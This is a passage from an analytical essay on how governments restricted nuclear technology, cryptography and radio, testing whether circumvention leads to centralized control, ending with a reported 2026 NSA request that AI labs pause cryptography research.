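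Scholars dispute why the suppliers acted. Gheorghe points to great-power politics, arguing that the superpowers could not run a cartel while they were bitter rivals, but could once relations improved in the mid-1970s. A review published by H-Diplo/ISSF offers a simpler explanation, that India's test shocked the suppliers into cooperating. The structural claim is that circumvention causes the tightening, so it depends on the second explanation. The timing supports that explanation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also counts against Gheorghe's account, since the superpowers negotiated it in the 1960s, well within the period she classes as intense rivalry. But a shock could not have produced a cartel if Moscow had refused to join, so better relations were probably necessary too.

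The next country to evade the controls, Iraq, was a member of the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that it had been running a large secret enrichment programme. Part of the programme used electromagnetic separation, a method from the American wartime project that most experts considered obsolete, so hardly anyone had been looking for it. The consultants of 1946 had worried that inspectors would miss a technology because it was new to them, but this one was missed because it was old.

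In 1997 the IAEA's members agreed on the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which a country declares much more of its nuclear industry, gives inspectors access at short notice, and lets them take samples to detect undeclared work. This made inspections far more intrusive without taking civilian technology away from anyone. Some governments wanted to make the protocol compulsory, at least for buyers of nuclear technology, but it remained voluntary. More than 130 countries have since brought it into force.

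The third leak came through a business run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to the enrichment company Urenco and took home designs for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate uranium-235 from heavier uranium. The designs became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme. Khan's network of middlemen and workshops later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Earlier controls helped create the network, because buyers turned to private firms for parts once governments would no longer sell enrichment plants openly. Carelessness also contributed, and the Carnegie Endowment lists the Netherlands, Germany and China among the countries that had been lax about protecting sensitive technology.

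The network's exposure in 2003 and 2004 revived demands for something like the 1946 plan. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, proposed confining enrichment and reprocessing to plants under multinational control. President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse to sell equipment for either process to any country that did not already have a full-scale, working plant. Bush's proposal would have closed the group of countries with the technology to new members (level 4), and the strictest version of ElBaradei's would have come close to level 5.

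Neither became a rule. Countries that hoped to eventually enrich uranium objected that the treaty had promised them access to peaceful technology. In April 2004 the UN Security Council did pass Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw trafficking by private groups and to control its own exports. The resolution increased the number of governments running export controls and left each in charge of its own. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group published conditions that a buyer of enrichment technology must meet, such as treaty membership and full inspection, but suppliers can still refuse a buyer that meets them all.

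Khan's designs came from a multinational plant, which made an awkward precedent for such plants. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in a treaty of March 1970 to develop centrifuges jointly, and their companies founded Urenco the following year, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. Fewer plants mean fewer places to guard, but putting three countries' work in one company also let a single employee of a contractor see much of it.

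The last column of the table counts the states that had built a bomb by then and still had it.

| Step | Strictest major proposal | What governments adopted | States with the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| World authority, 1946 | Level 5 for mining, enrichment and plutonium | Nothing | 1 |
| Atoms for Peace and the IAEA, 1953–57 | An international stock of nuclear material | Level 3 for imports, on easy terms | 3 |
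| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Level 4 for the bomb | Level 4 for the bomb, level 1 for civilian plants | 6 |
| Suppliers Group, 1975–78 | An end to sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants | Level 3 for imports, on strict terms | 7 |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Compulsory wider inspection | Level 1 with wider inspection, for volunteers | 8 |
| Response to Khan, 2003–11 | Level 4 or 5 for enrichment | Level 3 for imports, with published conditions | 8, then 9 from 2006 |

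Rules became stricter after all three leaks, so the nuclear record supports the premise that controllers tighten rules when people get around them. It gives much less support to the prediction that power will centralize. Governments repeatedly stopped short of the strictest proposals, and the number of states with the bomb grew. No rule has made a country give up a bomb it had built; South Africa chose to dismantle its weapons around 1990. Civilian enrichment has stayed between levels 1 and 3 for more than fifty years despite serious leaks, which makes it an intermediate regime. Whether it counts as successful depends on how much the controls contributed to keeping the number of nuclear states down to nine.

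### Do supply controls still work?

The physicist R. Scott Kemp thinks supplier rules stopped being decisive decades ago. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he studied the history of the gas centrifuge and formerly secret British and American government studies. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says his team went through 21 centrifuge programmes, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and worked out what it takes to build a basic machine.

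A plant that enriches uranium for weapons can be far smaller than it was in 1946. The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes an article by Kemp that compares two plants. The one at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres under a single roof, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

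Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that, by Kemp's count, 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could now find. (A summary by Jenkins gives the figure as 13 out of 20.) Kemp concludes that access to technology stopped being a real barrier in the 1970s and 1980s. Small centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect. He therefore wants governments to focus on why states want the bomb, and to reduce the threats they face and the prestige it brings.

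If Kemp is right, nuclear restrictions became much easier to circumvent, as the critics assumed in their first premise. But neither a world monopoly nor a rush to acquire nuclear weapons followed, and the spread of these weapons slowed as enrichment was getting easier. By Gheorghe's count, seven countries acquired them between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014.

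Gheorghe would answer that the suppliers' cartel closed the market at the same time. That explains the countries that needed to buy a plant better than the ones in Kemp's study that could build their own. Gheorghe also says that her study does not examine why countries want the bomb, only how those that have already decided to seek one, or to get within easy reach of one, get the means. So her theory can explain why a determined buyer failed, but not why so many governments never tried to buy.

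Many countries capable of building nuclear weapons chose not to. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. In MIT News, Kemp attributes this restraint mostly to politics, since a country with no serious enemy would lose more from a quarrel with the United States and its allies than it would gain from a weapon. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) similarly argues against the conventional view that civilian nuclear power tends to lead to weapons.

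Supply controls still matter for countries whose own programmes are weak. Libya bought equipment from Khan but never got a working enrichment plant from it. Kemp says poor organization held back Libya's programme, and possibly Iraq's, and accepts that technology controls can make such problems worse. Controls can also give other governments time to notice a programme and apply pressure. But Kemp's cases can't show how often controls discouraged a country from starting, because his 21 programmes would not include a government that gave up before it began.

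*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines the two explanations. Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to force reluctant countries to comply, and that they could do so only because most countries complied willingly in exchange for the treaty's benefits. If two superpowers can coerce only five countries at a time, for example, they can enforce a treaty that a hundred countries accept and five resist, but not one that fifty resist. Each country that complies also makes compliance safer for its neighbours, who have less reason to fear that a local rival will get the bomb. Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on the treaty's negotiation and on a data set of how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement have substantially reduced the spread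 of nuclear weapons.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti has reservations (Maddux 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*). He puts more weight on the Soviet Union's growing nuclear strength, which forced both superpowers to stabilize Europe, and on Soviet fears of a West German bomb. He writes that Cold War strategy prevailed when it clashed with non-proliferation. Pakistan is a good example. Its nuclear programme had been a major problem for Washington, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the Carter administration wanted Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said the Americans still objected to the programme but "we will now set that aside for the time being".

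Another article in the same forum, by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, shows how the United States handled the nuclear programmes of Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. American officials first tried to stop the programmes. When that failed, they pressed the three countries to keep their weapons hidden and not to test them. Unlike the officials Mises describes, who answer every failure with another control, they practised leak tolerance by accepting some failures and trying to limit the damage.

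Low demand for nuclear weapons probably does more than supply controls to explain why there are nine nuclear states and not thirty. Supply controls explain some of the delays and failures among states that tried to build the weapons. The two effects are hard to separate because outside pressure affects what governments want. A government that stays non-nuclear because it has an American security guarantee may look as though it never wanted the bomb. Bell and colleagues (2023) credit much of the success of nonproliferation to American military and economic power, and to a domestic consensus that made American promises and threats believable.

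### Force and the case of Iran

The scale of control covers rules about access, but a government that fails to enforce a rule can also bomb the facility. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Bas and Coe model the decision to attack as a problem of incomplete information, in which one state works on a nuclear weapon and a second state sees only part of that work. Unless the two make a deal, the second state attacks once the weapon seems imminent. Because it may misjudge the progress, it can fail to anticipate the weapon or start a war by mistake. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because of a nuclear programme that Iraq no longer had.

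Iran, a member of the treaty, had built its enrichment programme partly on Khan's centrifuge technology and had hidden much of the early work from inspectors. In 2015 it accepted tight limits on enrichment and close inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. The United States left the agreement anyway in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In this case, a country that controlled access to the technology abandoned a compromise that was working, and much of the circumvention came afterwards.

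On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran, which the United States joined. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. A second American and Israeli war against Iran began on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Hürriyet Daily News reports in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* that nuclear sites were attacked again.

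The attacks reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also caused inspections to collapse. The IAEA puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60% at 440.9 kilograms, which could be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, to the weapons-grade level of about 90%. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have been unable to do so since June 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Outsiders cannot be sure where the stock is. The only Iranian site that inspectors visited in the third quarter of 2026 was the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

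Iran had also told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing started. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In terms of Bas and Coe's model, the watcher now sees less, so its next decision about whether to attack will be more of a guess.

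On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pressed it to let inspectors back in. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption confused the victim with the aggressor, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran says it will resume its obligations when conditions permit but cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens further attacks.

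Iran was still in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in late November 2026. In September, a member of parliament had submitted an urgent proposal to withdraw, but a colleague on the national security committee said that senior officials had given guidance against leaving, the Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026) reported. The colleague thought that Iran should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon. On 23 November, the committee's chairman, Ebrahim Azizi, said that parliament could pass a withdrawal law quickly if the leadership decided to leave, according to Russia's Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026). A country can legally leave the treaty on three months' notice. North Korea, the only country to have announced its withdrawal, did so in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

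Critics of restriction can fairly point to Iran, where Israel and the United States, both nuclear-armed, used force to decide which technology another country could have. But the leak of nuclear technology alone does not explain the attacks. Pakistan took enrichment technology, built a bomb and sold the designs to others, and the United States never bombed its nuclear plants. Japan and Brazil enrich uranium under inspection without being attacked. Iran's long conflict with Israel and the United States explains why it was treated differently. Those two governments made the decision to attack, not the IAEA or any other licensing body that had gradually accumulated power.

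The nuclear powers may now find it harder to cooperate. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the system that superpower cooperation had supported. In *Market of Doom*, Gheorghe expects rivalry among several great powers to bring back the competition among suppliers that helped China, India and Israel get the bomb. If these forecasts are right, nuclear controls are more likely to weaken and leave more countries with the bomb than to centralize power.

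## Cryptography: controls that tightened and then collapsed

Encryption uses a secret key to scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. A key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so finding a 56-bit key by trial and error can take 65,536 times as long as finding a 40-bit key.

Encryption now protects almost everything people do with money online, as Ben-Sasson explains in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026). It doesn't depend on a physical material like uranium, so a government that wants to restrict it has to control papers, software and people rather than mines and enrichment plants.

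Until the 1970s the US government rarely had to restrict access to cryptography. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the field was largely confined to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and the most advanced techniques were classified. Because this case starts close to level 5 on the scale of control, it can show what controllers do when they start to lose a monopoly, but not a drift towards one.

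### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can tap. The NSA regarded the technique as classified, although Diffie and Hellman had developed it without using classified information.

The next year the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers scheduled a symposium with several papers on cryptography and received a letter warning that the talks might break arms export law. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only a home address but worked for the NSA. Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own initiative. The symposium went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some of the graduate students' papers to ensure their universities' legal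 backing.

The government did use the law against inventors. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied, through a foundation, for a patent on an encryption device by the computer scientist George Davida. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the principles of the invention secret, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason, no time limit and no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle also received a secrecy order, for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Both cases caused a public outcry, and the government had lifted both orders by October 1978.

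The NSA also proposed a law that would have made it a crime to publish certain cryptographic research without a licence from the agency, according to Pierce (1984) in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (level 3). The Justice Department had already advised, in a memorandum of May 1978, that the arms regulations were unconstitutional where they required scientists to get approval before publishing their own ideas. According to The Encryption Compendium, the NSA failed to get its law because the proposal clashed with the policy aims of Congress and the Carter administration.

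The outcome was a much milder, voluntary system. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education set up a study group, which considered compulsory review and rejected it. Its members had no security clearances and felt they couldn't judge how much secrecy was needed. In 1981 they recommended that the NSA invite researchers to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, and had to explain why as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member panel, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, and was free to ignore the result. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would be the first step towards a compulsory one.

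That didn't happen. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. Pierce nevertheless called the scheme a failure, quoting a judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. But the field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a large share. The National Research Council found in 1996 that the review was still running, that the NSA had requested only a few changes, and that research seemed to have suffered no lasting harm.

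The NSA was not entirely satisfied. Wallerstein writes that its main worry was that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might slip through. The agency accepted that risk for at least fifteen years, even though it had so much to lose from a leak.

### A weapon on the export list

The government had far more power over exports. The State Department licensed encryption devices as munitions, and violators faced up to two years in prison and a fine of $100,000. The rules also covered "technical data", which the department defined so broadly that a federal appeals court thought the basic principles of the diesel engine would count, since armies use trucks. At first few businesses had much to lose. By Pierce's figures, American exports of cryptographic devices were worth $800,000 in 1978 and $1.8 million in 1979.

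Meanwhile, another part of the government was spreading encryption at home. In 1977 the National Bureau of Standards approved the Data Encryption Standard (DES), based on a cipher from IBM, for unclassified government use and recommended it to business. IBM's version had used a 128-bit key and the standard used 56 bits, so critics suspected that the NSA, which had advised on the changes, wanted a cipher it could break. The shorter key did weaken DES, but other changes the NSA suggested strengthened it against a form of attack that few people outside the agency knew about.

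By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES. It then tried to gain more control by announcing that after 1988 it would endorse only its own classified hardware designs, which were incompatible with DES. Banks and other businesses faced the cost of replacing their equipment, and the dispute helped persuade Congress to pass the Computer Security Act of 1987. The act put a civilian body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in charge of unclassified standards, so the NSA had to share control.

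Software was harder to keep in the country than hardware. In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed that programs with keys of up to 40 bits could be exported after a quick review, while most stronger products stayed on the munitions list. This loosened the rules only for encryption that a well-equipped agency could break, and soon others could break it too. In 1995 a researcher in France found the 40-bit key to a message encrypted by the Netscape web browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

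### Clipper and key recovery

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that encrypted calls with DES. It was the first encrypted phone marketed by a major company. Officials feared a mass market in phones that defeated wiretaps. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced an alternative, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls but let the police listen in.

The chip used Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. Each chip also had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each store half of a copy. At the start of a call, the phone sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could get the two halves, combine them to recover the call's key, and decrypt the call. Storing spare keys with a third party is called key escrow.

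NIST adopted the standard in February 1994, although nearly all the written comments it received opposed the plan. Use was voluntary, and few people apart from government agencies bought the AT&T phone that contained the chip. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could evade the police access. The receiving phone accepted the extra block if it passed a 16-bit check, so a computer could find a fake block that passed after about 65,000 tries. Callers could then use the NSA's strong cipher without the police being able to decrypt the call with their key.

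Clipper would have centralized the ability to read other people's messages. It would not have reduced the number of people with encryption, and might even have increased it, so counting the people who have a technology would miss this kind of power.

In 1995 officials proposed easier exports for software with keys of up to 64 bits if an authorized third party held copies of the keys. In late 1996 President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. For two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to build "key recovery" into later ones, and officials would check their progress every six months. Key recovery was a broader version of escrow, in which a company could hold the spare keys and hand them over when the law required it.

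The bargain let companies export stronger encryption than before, but in return the government wanted a say in how they designed their software, which they sold in much the same form to Americans. With Clipper, the government had designed a product itself and hoped people would buy it. Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, wanted to cover domestic sales too. In September 1997 the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill, never enacted, that would have required encryption products sold in the United States from 2000 onwards to give the police access to readable text.

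| Leak | What officials wanted | What took effect |
|---|---|---|
| University research, 1976–77 | A licence to publish | Voluntary review of papers |
| An encrypted phone, 1992 | Spare keys held by two agencies | A voluntary standard with few buyers |
| Strong software at home and abroad, 1991–96 | Key recovery in exported products | 56-bit exports for firms that promised it |
| The same software, 1997 | Police access built into all products sold | Nothing |

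The critics' argument fits the demands in the middle column well. Each demand responded to a leak and reached further into the market than the one before. The argument fits the rules in the last column less well, because after the secrecy orders of 1978 the government mostly allowed more than it had before and tried to get something in return.

### Why the government gave up

In September 1998 the administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. A year later it announced that it would stop limiting key length in most exports, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. Supporters of the controls had suffered several setbacks at about the same time.

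Free encryption software had been reaching other countries for years. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, an email encryption program with 128-bit keys, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The export rules didn't apply to printed books, so supporters later printed PGP's source code in books, carried them to Europe and scanned the code back into computers.

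Foreign companies were also selling encryption. In June 1999 researchers led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. American controls could stop foreign buyers from getting such products from American firms, but not from getting them elsewhere.

The 56-bit compromise then lost its technical basis. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. A criminal gang could now afford to break the strongest encryption that the 56-bit limit let companies sell to foreign customers. The machine could test about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, searching every 40-bit key takes 12 seconds and searching every 56-bit key takes nine days, but searching every 128-bit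 key would take about 10^20 years.

Officials had also lost the argument that outsiders would agree with them if they knew the secrets. Congress had asked the National Research Council for an independent study, and 13 of the 16 committee members had security clearances and received classified briefings. In May 1996 the committee concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, even though it would make some police and intelligence work harder. It recommended that no law limit encryption within the United States and that the government gradually relax export controls, starting with 56-bit products. It also thought the government should test escrow on its own communications before promoting it to others.

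The political pressure came from software companies, which were losing foreign customers. Online shopping gave banks and retailers a reason to join them. By 1999, more than half the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill that would have removed most of the controls.

The courts threatened the remaining controls. When Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, asked to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, the State Department told him he would need an arms export licence. He sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals panel ruled two to one in May 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no prompt access to a court. (Whether the weights of an AI model count as speech is a separate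 dispute.) The court granted the government's request for a rehearing and withdrew the panel's opinion, but the government issued the new rules before the court could decide the case again, so the ruling never became binding precedent.

Leaks alone don't explain why the controls collapsed when they did, since PGP had been available abroad for eight years. But the controls became more costly during those years. Encryption, a market worth less than $2 million a year in 1979, had become part of nearly every piece of business software that American companies sold. The government behaved much like the cost-minimizing controller in the model, which works harder for a while and then gives up. The collapse also partly resembles Volokh's slippery slope, in that few people by 1999 liked the middle position, a rule that annoyed exporters without stopping criminals. But they abandoned it for freer access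 rather than a stricter ban.

The harms that officials had predicted were slow to appear. In 2010, for example, the federal courts' annual wiretap report listed six wiretaps in which police encountered encryption, and they still obtained the readable text in all six. Default encryption on phones and messaging services later made the problem much more common.

### What remained

The rules of 2000 kept a one-time technical review for many products, licences for some sales to foreign governments, and a ban on exports to countries under embargo. People who published encryption source code on the internet only had to send the government a copy or the web address. This notice is level 1 on the scale. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped it for code that uses standard cryptography, so most programmers who publish encryption code no longer have to notify anyone. Some of these controls have lasted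 more than 25 years, but they restrict so little that they are weak evidence that an intermediate regime can succeed.

Demand for access to encrypted messages continued after the export controls ended. When the Clinton administration announced the retreat in 1999, it also asked Congress for $80 million over four years for an FBI technical centre that would help the police deal with encrypted evidence. This pointed towards what researchers now call lawful hacking, in which the police leave encryption alone and, with a warrant, break into a suspect's phone or computer through an existing flaw. Blaze and three other security researchers argued for this approach in 2014. Lawful hacking is hard to use against everybody because each break-in takes effort, and it doesn't require building a weakness into every product.

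In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, but dropped the case after an outside company found another way to unlock it. The main objection to this approach, known as lawful hacking, is that it gives governments a reason to keep security flaws secret instead of getting them fixed. In 2017 someone published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and the WannaCry worm used one of them to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

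Other governments have kept asking for built-in access to encrypted data. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups, including those of users outside Britain, according to press reports. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British customers. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, said Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October the British press reported a new order that covered only British users. This supports the critics, since British users who had broken no rule lost a form of encryption still available elsewhere. But Apple had been offering the feature legally, so the British demand wasn't a response to evasion.

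In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to detect child sexual abuse material. Only the sender and recipient can read an end-to-end encrypted message, so a service that received such an order would have to scan messages on the user's phone before encrypting them. The European Parliament wanted to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member states agreed on a position that made scanning voluntary, but they still had to negotiate a final text with the Parliament. As with Clipper, officials asked for access to everyone's messages and then fell back on a voluntary scheme.

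### December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the advisory, in which the agency explained that AI companies had told the government of discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use.

The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had privately gone further. According to people familiar with the matter, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei 2026) also reported that the administration had asked for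 a pause, and that it was unclear whether every company had agreed. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. By 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), so both the request and its terms remain contested.

OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They saw no immediate threat to the public and didn't mention a pause.

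Anthropic had been much more open a few months before. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Neither attack affected any system in use. In November the company first shared its findings on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind many post-quantum ciphers, in private, as Knodel recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026). It published them at the end of the month. The companies seem to withhold more when a discovery threatens systems that people depend on, which is a more defensible rule than keeping the whole field secret.

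The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about when they disclose an attack, but objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust ciphers because they have survived attempts to break them, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting cryptography. The joint statement still supports her argument, because if two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other, a third could too.

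The case for a pause depends on how long the switch to post-quantum cryptography would take. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier plans, and many organizations will be slower. The Singapore Consensus put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. If the same gap applies to codebreaking, outsiders could be finding such weaknesses before most of the world has switched. Even a few months' delay would be valuable then, but a pause could delay only rivals who would steal or copy the companies' work, not those who would get there independently.

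The 1981 voluntary review is the obvious precedent, since the NSA again relied on cooperation instead of a new law. But the reported 2026 request goes further. In 1981 researchers could study whatever they liked, and the agency reviewed finished papers. A pause would stop the work before there was anything to review, and a small approved team would be a closed group of holders (level 4). The 1981 scheme also had published terms and an appeal panel on which the NSA's appointees were a minority. The 2026 talks stayed secret for months, and no outside panel is known to have reviewed the request. VandeHei compares the NSA's wider role in checking unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime".

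The people being asked have changed too. In the early 1980s the field was a few dozen researchers, mostly academics who built their careers on publishing. Now a few companies have the strongest models and can keep a discovery to themselves. They did so here, and the NSA received the "blockbuster" it had worried about in 1982 before any journal did. Restriction is therefore easier than it was in Davida's day, but only because the ability to make such discoveries was already concentrated.

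The NSA's aim has also partly reversed. It used to worry that published research would give foreign governments ciphers it couldn't break, and now it wants everyone to adopt stronger ciphers quickly. This builds resilience, and it means that secrecy about an attack on a cipher can end once nobody uses that cipher, because the attack can then do little harm except to old messages. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and new ciphers can't protect what they have already copied.

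## Radio and telephone: licensing, monopoly and their partial undoing

Governments restricted radio because ordinary users interfered with each other's signals, whereas they restrict uranium and encryption mainly because of what enemies and criminals might do with them. A radio receiver picks up every transmitter within range on the frequency it is tuned to, so if two stations share a frequency, listeners hear both. If the stations' frequencies differ slightly, listeners also hear a whistle. For example, stations at 1,000,000 and 1,001,000 waves a second produce a steady tone of 1,000 waves a second. The interference stops only if one of the stations changes frequency, broadcasts at other times, moves away or turns down its power.

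AT&T, which ran most American telephones, gave a similar reason for keeping other firms' equipment off its lines. It argued that one customer's faulty device could spoil other people's calls.

### The Navy's bid for radio

Confused radio messages after the *Titanic* sank in April 1912 helped persuade Congress to regulate. Under the Radio Act of that August, reprinted in U.S. Congress' *Radio Laws of the U S* (1931), nobody could transmit across state lines without a licence from the secretary of commerce and labor. Amateurs had to use wavelengths of 200 metres or less, which engineers thought almost useless over long distances. (Amateurs later showed that short waves could cross the Atlantic.)

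When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the Navy took over commercial stations and the government shut down amateur ones. In December 1918 the secretary of the Navy, Josephus Daniels, asked Congress to pass a bill making the Navy's control permanent. He argued that interference made radio a natural monopoly, so the only choice was whether the government or a company should run it. Amateurs and radio companies protested, and the bill died in committee.

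The Navy instead helped create a private company. In 1919 General Electric was about to sell its best long-distance transmitters to the British-controlled Marconi company, and naval officers asked it not to. General Electric set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which bought Marconi's American business and limited foreign ownership to 20%. Over the next two years RCA, General Electric, AT&T and Westinghouse agreed to share their radio patents, which gave them great power over who could make radio equipment.

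Neither episode fits the critics' argument well. The Navy took control of radio because of the war, and RCA grew out of rivalry with Britain and a pool of patents. Neither required anyone to evade a rule. The Navy's monopoly also ended soon after the war, and a 1932 antitrust settlement required General Electric and Westinghouse to give up their stakes in RCA.

### How the government lost control and got it back

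Regular broadcasting began in the United States in 1920. By the end of 1922 the country had more than 500 stations, 74 of which belonged to universities and colleges. To get a licence, an applicant had to do little more than send a postcard to Herbert Hoover, the secretary of commerce, who chose each station's frequency. When frequencies ran short, Hoover began turning applicants away.

The Intercity Radio Company had been sending wireless telegrams from New York since January 1920. Its licence ran out in November 1921, and Hoover refused to renew it because, according to Bethel University's *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc*, he could not find a wavelength where Intercity would not interfere with other stations. In 1923 a federal appeals court ruled that he had to license anyone who met the conditions in the 1912 act. A radio licence was therefore at level 2 on the scale of control, although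 Hoover could still choose the wavelength.

Zenith, a radio manufacturer, then challenged that power too. Hoover had given its Chicago station two hours a week on a frequency it shared with a station in Denver. Zenith moved to a frequency that the United States had agreed to leave to Canada, and the government took the company to court. In April 1926 a federal judge in Illinois ruled that the secretary could not add conditions of his own to a licence. The acting attorney general reached the same conclusion in July.

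Stations could now pick their own frequency, power and hours, and Hoover still had to license every newcomer. Almost 200 new stations went on the air over the next seven months, and some existing ones changed frequency or raised their power. The Federal Judicial Center describes the result as "chaos on the airwaves".

In February 1927 Congress passed a new Radio Act, which created a Federal Radio Commission that could refuse a licence if it thought a station would not serve the "public interest, convenience or necessity" (level 3). Under U.S. Congress' *United States Radio Act of 1927* (1927), a licence gave a station the use of a channel for a limited time, "but not the ownership thereof".

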